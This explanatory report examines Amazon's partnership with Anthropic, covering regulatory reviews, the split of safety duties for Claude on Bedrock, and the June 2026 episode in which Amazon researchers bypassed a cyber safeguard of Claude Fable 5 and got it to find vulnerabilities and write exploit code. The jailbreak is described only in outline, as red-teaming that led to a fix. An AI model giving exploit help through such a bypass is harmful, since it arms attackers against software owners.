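The CMA considered whether all this gave Amazon "material influence", the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under British merger law. It noted that an agreement to supply computing power can create material influence if the developer becomes dependent on the supplier. Amazon has consistently denied having it. The CMA did not decide the question, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies together did not supply at least a quarter of any relevant UK market.

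The Independent's headline, *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, is misleading because the regulator found that it lacked jurisdiction, as Amazon's spokesperson also said. One ground for that decision, that Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, no longer holds. By April 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. If only half a per cent of that came from Britain, its UK turnover would be about $150 million, well above the threshold.

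The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies kept rights to equity and shares of revenue, and gained certain "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". This finding covers all three partnerships, so it doesn't show that Amazon has every one of these rights. The report doesn't judge whether anyone broke the law.

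Both authorities were reviewing competition and did not examine whether Amazon could make Anthropic delay a launch or strengthen a safeguard, so their findings are only indirect evidence about safety. The April 2026 deal probably increased Amazon's informal influence, since Anthropic would struggle to replace several gigawatts of computing capacity quickly. But Amazon would also lose a great deal from a serious dispute, and Anthropic runs its work on several kinds of chip and also sells Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

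### Amazon's ties to OpenAI

Amazon also has a large deal with OpenAI, another frontier developer. OpenAI has made Amazon a commitment similar in size to Anthropic's, and Bedrock also hosts OpenAI's models.

Amazon may also own part of OpenAI. Doolpa's *Amazon Commits Up to $25 Billion More to Anthropic* (2026) describes the April deal as mirroring, "almost line-for-line", one Amazon made with OpenAI two months earlier. If the resemblance extends to the investment, that earlier deal gave Amazon a stake in OpenAI. But Doolpa is a weak source for a transaction of that size, and Amazon's commercial relationship with OpenAI is much better documented than any shareholding.

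Even without a shareholding, the OpenAI deal means that Amazon relies on the judgement of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bedrock customers can choose between leading models from the two developers, each of which tests its own models under its own policy.

### Who does what for Claude on Bedrock

None of the Framework's tests or approvals apply to Claude. The two companies divide the work as follows:

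| Task | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Tests Claude and decides which models need extra safeguards | Has published no test of Claude against the Framework's thresholds |
| Release decision | Decides whether and when to release a model | Makes it available on Bedrock |
| Weight security | Protects the copies it controls | Protects the copies on Bedrock |
| Real-time filtering | Builds the classifiers that block dangerous requests | Has helped to test and improve Claude's protections |
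| Abuse monitoring | Sets the requirement to keep and review data | Keeps the data and reviews it |
| Incident response | Repairs safeguards and can suspend customers | Reports weaknesses and can suspend customers |

Outside organisations help Anthropic test its models, but little of this help is known to come from Amazon. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic has also given a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. Amazon's security staff have worked with Anthropic on Fable's protections, and Amazon belongs to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest cyber models for defensive work. Amazon therefore has first-hand experience of what the models can do. But testing a model's safeguards does not measure its underlying capability, and Amazon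 has not published its own estimate of that capability.

Anthropic has made a long-term commitment to supply future models to Bedrock. Amazon has no publicly known obligation to offer all of them, so it could presumably refuse a model it thought unsafe. AWS announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released it, so any safety review by Amazon must have taken place before then. AWS did not describe a review in its announcement, and it attributed the main claims about the model's abilities to Anthropic.

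Amazon is more clearly responsible for protecting the weights. Anthropic describes Bedrock in its *Service Specific Terms* as "hosted and managed" by AWS, so a thief who broke into Bedrock's servers would be defeating Amazon's security. Amazon has long experience securing servers, which is a reason for a developer to trust Bedrock with a valuable model. But Claude also runs on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the weights could be stolen there even if Amazon protected its own copies perfectly.

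When someone finds a way around Claude's safeguards, Anthropic fixes the problem. After Amazon's researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also announces a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

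AWS accepts this arrangement. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, refers readers to Anthropic's commitments on responding to reported problems and sets out no separate response times for AWS.

### How the review of Claude's users moved to Amazon

Abuse monitoring is the task that has changed most. Until June 2026, AWS used only automated systems to monitor Bedrock for abuse. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised customers that no person would review their prompts or the model's answers, and that Bedrock would not store either. AWS could share classifier statistics with a model's developer, but not the conversations.

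This protected customers' privacy but made some attacks hard to notice. A criminal might ask Claude to explain one function of a hospital's software on Monday, write a harmless-looking test on Tuesday and adapt it on Wednesday. Each request might pass a filter, but anyone who read all three would recognize an attack being prepared. Anthropic has special rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rules exist because some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so the safeguards need a stored record. Anthropic decides which models are covered, and the rules apply on every platform that offers those models.

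At launch, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to let AWS send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that the data had stayed inside that boundary for every earlier model on Bedrock. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that Amazon had stopped being a neutral broker and become "a passthrough" for Anthropic's demands.

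AWS took over the review about three months later, when it launched Fable 5.1 at the start of September with human review "by Amazon personnel" and no requirement to share data with Anthropic. On 2 September, AWS removed from its contract a sentence on transferring content to Anthropic, according to the *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS currently keeps prompts and outputs from Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, may review them, and does not share them with Anthropic.

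It is unclear which requests humans can review. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in a version that lists only Fable 5 and 5.1, limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. The data retention page, which also covers Fable 5.2, allows review of any request. Anthropic requires storage for at least 30 days and AWS stores data for at most 30, so both descriptions are accurate only if AWS keeps everything for exactly 30 days.

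The rules differ considerably between models on Bedrock:

| Model | What AWS keeps | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Automated, with possible human review by AWS |
| OpenAI's models, except the open-weight ones | Traffic flagged by a classifier, for up to 30 days | Automated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Filtering at the time of use only |
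| Ergo | Nothing | Filtering at the time of use only |

AWS reviews customers' content only when a model's developer requires it, so its strictest monitoring follows Anthropic's rules. Amazon has chosen no such monitoring for Ergo, its own most capable model. A reasonable explanation is that anyone determined to misuse Ergo can download it and avoid Bedrock. Still, the contrast suggests that Amazon would not have introduced human review unless Anthropic had insisted on it.

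With the move to Amazon, customers who trust AWS with their data no longer have to trust Anthropic too, but misuse may be harder to spot. Anthropic builds the classifiers and sees how people misuse Claude on its own platform. If an attacker uses Bedrock one day and Anthropic's own service the next, each company may see only part of the pattern. According to ConductAtlas, AWS may give Anthropic request metadata for attributing usage. The metadata may help Anthropic find out who used Claude and how much, but it won't show what they asked.

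Customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that AWS and Anthropic built together, are exempt from any retention when they use Fable until 31 December 2026. Later they should be able to keep the records in their own AWS accounts, where software will check them without human review. A bank with strict confidentiality rules is an unlikely base for a cyberattack, so the exemption may add little risk. But while it lasts, nobody can look back through those customers' requests for the gradual misuse that Anthropic designed the rules to catch.

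### Investing, reselling and outsourcing

A company outsources a duty when it hands the work to another company and keeps some means of checking that the work is done properly. For example, an airline must keep its aircraft safe to fly. If it hires a repair firm to service the engines and inspects the firm's records, it has outsourced maintenance. The airline still has the duty, so it can't excuse a crash by blaming the repair firm.

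An airline that buys shares in an aircraft manufacturer may hope that the manufacturer builds safe aircraft, but the airline hasn't delegated any of its own work. A travel agent that sells tickets depends on the airline's maintenance but never had a duty to service engines.

Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and hosts Claude on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude there, and customers agree to Anthropic's terms and usage policy. Anthropic can suspend a customer who breaks them. By contrast, AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed. For Claude, AWS doesn't maintain the model, but it controls the platform, screens customers and can cut off access.

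Amazon does outsource some safety work on its own models. Its Framework requires it to test whether Nova could help people with weapons. Amazon brought in Nemesys Insights to run the human studies, and its own staff assessed the results. This arrangement meets all three parts of the definition, and Anthropic had no known role in it.

### The argument that Amazon outsources frontier safety

No prominent critic is known to have set out the full argument that Amazon has outsourced frontier safety to Anthropic. The "passthrough" complaint from Securosis comes closest, but it concerns who can see customers' data. The argument would need to run roughly like this:

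1. Amazon has a duty to prevent severe harm from every frontier model it offers, including Claude.
2. Amazon has handed the work of meeting this duty to Anthropic.
3. Amazon keeps some means of checking Anthropic's work.
4. Claude accounts for most of the frontier risk in Amazon's business.
5. Amazon has therefore outsourced most of its frontier safety to Anthropic.

Amazon has accepted at least part of the duty. Herzog writes that when AWS releases models it considers its responsibilities "to the Internet and society as a whole". Her post is about the return of Fable 5 to Bedrock, so she is including Anthropic's models. AWS also applies its own responsible AI policy to customers who use third-party models. But Amazon has published no promise to measure Claude's capabilities or to withhold it if they cross a threshold, and the frontier rules in California and the European Union fall mainly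 on a model's developer. Amazon is best understood as a host, with a duty to secure the weights, watch for abuse and stop offering a model it has good reason to think dangerous.

The claim that Amazon handed the safety work on Claude to Anthropic is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic adopted its first safety policy in the same month as Amazon's first investment, and it tests Claude to meet its own commitments, which would still apply if Bedrock closed. Google and Microsoft also offer Claude, so if hosting the model counts as outsourcing safety to Anthropic, all three of the largest cloud companies have done it. Any company that hosts another company's model would also be outsourcing safety, so the criticism would not be specific to Amazon.

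For abuse monitoring, Anthropic relies on Amazon. Anthropic set the requirement for human review and at first planned to receive the data itself, but Amazon's staff now do the reviewing. AWS doesn't share the conversations with Anthropic, so Anthropic can't use them to check the quality of Amazon's reviews. Whether it can check in some other way isn't public.

Amazon has ways to check on Anthropic. Its staff can attack Claude's safeguards, as they did in June 2026, and its managers can raise concerns under the rights the CMA described. It could also take a model off Bedrock. These powers are useful, but no public agreement entitles Amazon to see Anthropic's unpublished test results or to approve a release. If Amazon can examine Anthropic's safety work only by attacking the safeguards, it can't check that work very well.

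Claude plausibly accounts for much of the frontier risk in Amazon's business. The newest Claude models score well above Ergo on Amazon's own tests and have very many customers on Bedrock. But OpenAI's strongest models are comparable to Claude, and Ergo carries a risk of its own because Amazon can't recall the weights. Nobody has published the usage figures or risk estimates that would show which models pose the most risk.

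Amazon never gave Anthropic the central tasks of testing Claude and deciding whether to release it, so the conclusion doesn't follow. But Amazon does depend on Anthropic to judge whether some of the most powerful models on Bedrock are safe, and it has published no standard of its own that those models must meet.

The partnership does not seem to have made Amazon less careful with its own models. Amazon tested Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite, expanded its weapons studies between the two, and says it evaluated Ergo for more dangers than the Framework covers. If its leaders had become less careful because they felt the company already supported safety by funding Anthropic, one might expect Amazon to cite Anthropic's work in place of its own tests, or to let its own testing lapse. The gaps in Amazon's tests have simpler explanations, such as haste or the belief that Nova was too weak to be dangerous.

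### If Anthropic loosens its policy

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic turned many of its strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which gives the company more freedom to proceed when rivals do. Amazon did not have to respond to the change, so its Framework stayed the same and Bedrock continued to offer new Claude models. Amazon's promise to hold back an unsafe model is now firmer in one respect than Anthropic's, but it covers only Amazon's own, less capable models.

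The gap is clearest for cyberattacks, because Amazon has a threshold for them and Anthropic does not. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If Amazon had developed that model, the model would probably have reached Amazon's threshold, and Amazon would have had to test the safeguards and get its senior leaders' approval before release. Because Anthropic developed it, no published Amazon rule required either step.

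Anthropic added strong cyber safeguards to Fable 5 and doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. It chose to do this, and a later management under more commercial pressure could choose differently. The monitoring depends just as much on Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped designating new models as Covered Models, AWS would have no reason under its current rules to keep or review their traffic. The safeguards on Bedrock could weaken without anyone at Amazon having to approve the change.

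Amazon's dependence on Anthropic can also benefit the public. In June 2026, Anthropic made Bedrock customers accept stricter monitoring than AWS had ever required, even though this upset some of them. A careful developer can raise the standard on every cloud that carries its models, because a cloud company that wants those models has to accept the stricter standard.

Amazon could set minimum conditions for any frontier model on Bedrock, which would keep that benefit and protect Amazon if Anthropic became less careful. It could require the developer to share its capability test results before launch, show that its safeguards withstand attacks by experts, and agree to deadlines for fixing serious jailbreaks. Amazon wouldn't have to repeat the developer's tests, but it would have to say in advance which results would keep a model off Bedrock and be willing to apply that rule to Anthropic, in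 which it has invested $13 billion.

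## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 11 June 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the US government that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of the model's cyber safeguards. The next day the government restricted access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic took both offline worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return for nearly three weeks. Anthropic has since confirmed that Amazon's researchers found the bypass, but the press accounts of Jassy's conversations rely on unnamed sources.

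### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

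By Thursday 11 June, Amazon's researchers had found one. Anthropic later wrote that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain.

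The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an export control, a rule that requires government permission before a company supplies a technology to foreigners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an account in Fortune, explains that under the rule, giving a foreign national access counts as an export even inside the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

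A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### What Amazon reportedly told the government

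The Information, a technology news outlet, was the first to report Jassy's calls. GeekWire summarises that report and a later one by The Wall Street Journal. The Reuters version appears in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), and Nolan relays Politico's. The sourcing varies considerably:

| Claim | Reported by | Source given |
|---|---|---|
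| Jassy spoke to senior officials about the model | The Information, via GeekWire | Two people familiar with the conversations |
| Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns | Reuters, via Arab News | One unnamed person |
| Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others that Amazon had obtained information useful for cyberattacks | The Wall Street Journal, via GeekWire | Not stated in GeekWire's summary |
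| Amazon called on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies also called officials | Axios | Unnamed sources |
| Jassy raised the finding during a call about something else | Herrera and Nolan | Two people familiar with Amazon |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | Politico, via Nolan | One unnamed person |
| Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass | Herrera and Nolan | None |

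Jassy probably spoke to senior officials, since several news organisations reported it and Amazon did not deny it. But the outlets may have shared some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than fully independent reports would be.

It is much less clear who started the conversation. In Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call already planned on an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, which he did the same day. Politico's source said the government had asked for Amazon's view. Both could be true if officials had asked earlier and Jassy used the call to reply. But Amazon showed more initiative if it volunteered the warning than if it was answering a request.

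An Amazon spokesperson said that, for a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share the details of such discussions. The wording suggests that governments approach Amazon, which fits Politico's version, but the company did not confirm that this had happened with Fable 5 or that Jassy had spoken to anyone.

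Herrera and Nolan also report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. If he did, he was more candid about severe risk in private than in his letters to shareholders, and he was not asking the government to single out Anthropic.

### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Security researchers who find a flaw in another company's software usually tell that company first and give it time to fix the flaw. Herrera and Nolan's unsourced sentence is the only known report that Amazon did so. By the time Anthropic published its statement on 12 June, it had a copy of a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It shared Amazon's report with an outside expert, but it has not said when it received the report or who sent it.

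Amazon could have given Anthropic at most two days' notice, the time between the launch and Jassy's conversation with Bessent. That would be very short for an ordinary software flaw. It would be easier to justify if Amazon thought criminals could soon find the same bypass and do serious damage with it, but Amazon has not publicly assessed the danger.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic said the flaws Fable 5 found were minor, previously known and relatively simple. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. In its longer account on 30 June, Anthropic said every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It named eight of them, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 and one of Anthropic's own smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5.

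The later account was somewhat less reassuring than the 12 June statement, which had not mentioned any exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in finding the problem small, but two outside experts who commented on the report broadly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. GeekWire reports that Andrew Morris, the founder of GreyNoise Intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that the information was "still a long way from dangerous". Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Journal, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS NewsHour that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report considered the government's action an overreaction.

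Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a wide safety margin around dangerous ones. A jailbreak may get through the outer part of this margin and obtain only routine defensive work, while the filters still block attempts to build a serious attack. Anthropic says Amazon's finding was of this kind and exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

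Officials disagreed, and one told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the capability level set by Mythos. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a bypass by what the testers obtained or by what the filters were holding back. Showing that weaker models could produce the same output answers the first concern but not fully the second, because a more determined attacker might take the technique further than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic's analysis suggests that this would have been difficult, but outsiders cannot check without Amazon's report, which is not known to be public.

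### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side in a post on X. He said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

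The evidence supports Sacks better on withdrawal than on repair. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and Anthropic argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. But Anthropic did repair the bypass by 30 June, by training a new classifier to block it. No developer could be expected to do that in 90 minutes. Anthropic could have paused access while it worked, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have avoided the order. It is unclear from these accounts whether Anthropic offered that Friday to start a repair.

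Amazon's warning may have triggered the order without being its only cause. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had upset officials by adding about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti the government suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

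Sacks denied that the order was influenced by an older dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Axios asked why Amazon would do such damage to a company in which it was a major investor, but offered no answer.

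### How Anthropic got its models back

The government loosened the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic said Fable 5 would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

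The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's published list includes these promises:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
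- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of these continued existing work, since government testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic says the new classifier, a more immediate change, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The fix therefore inconveniences ordinary programmers, although Anthropic says the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

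### Amazon and Anthropic afterwards

Amazon stepped back from the negotiations between Anthropic and the government, according to Herrera and Nolan. An Amazon engineer told them that some colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

The two companies continued to work together. Anthropic says Amazon helped it and the government review the report during the suspension, and its 30 June post names Amazon's researchers without criticising them. Anthropic also says Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion of the jailbreak severity scale the two companies are drafting with others, because it gave attackers no more capability than existing tools. Amazon has not published its own score. By September, Amazon had taken over the human review of Fable traffic on Bedrock.

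### Amazon as a check on Anthropic

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 is the best public evidence that the company exercises its own judgement about Claude. Its researchers attacked the model's safeguards within days of launch, found a weakness that extensive earlier testing had not prevented, and wrote it up. Jassy then reportedly took the result to people with the power to act on it. A company that relied passively on Anthropic would have accepted its assurances and sold the model.

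The episode also temporarily deprived Amazon of one of the most capable models on Bedrock and put its investment in Anthropic at risk. That doesn't prove that Amazon knowingly put safety ahead of profit, since Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls. He may have expected a quiet request for a fix.

Amazon's judgement about the danger is harder to assess. If Anthropic's tests are right, Claude Opus 4.8 could produce the same exploit demonstration. Amazon sold that model on Bedrock without keeping any record of customers' requests. If Jassy was worried about all frontier models, as reported, his warning would be more consistent, but Amazon would also have needed to add safeguards across Bedrock. None of these accounts describes Amazon adding any, or pausing Fable 5 on Bedrock before the order, which it could have done without the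 government's help.

Amazon also acted without a published procedure. The Framework does not cover Claude, so its rules on who must be told about a bad test result did not apply. The Framework's general promise to share threat information with companies and government agencies is the closest match to what Amazon did, but it doesn't specify how serious a finding must be, whom Amazon should tell first or how long the developer should have to respond. For Fable 5, those decisions seem to have depended on Jassy and on what came up in a telephone call.

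Private warnings have some advantages. Publishing the details of a working bypass would help attackers, and a chief executive can reach a cabinet secretary faster than a formal process could. But secrecy kept the public from learning why hundreds of millions of people had lost access to a product, and it left Anthropic's account of the technical evidence largely unanswered. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI labs from being open with the government. A cloud company might likewise hesitate to report a modest flaw if it expected the government to shut down the whole model.

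The draft severity scale would partly address this problem by giving Amazon and Anthropic a common way to describe a finding. But as Anthropic describes it, the scale guides how developers respond to jailbreaks. It doesn't cover when a company that finds one in another developer's model should go to the government. Amazon could fill that gap by promising to tell the developer on the day it confirms a flaw, set a deadline based on severity, and alert the government if the developer misses the deadline or an attack is imminent. If such a rule had existed in June, outsiders could have judged whether Amazon gave Anthropic a fair chance to respond before Jassy spoke to Bessent.
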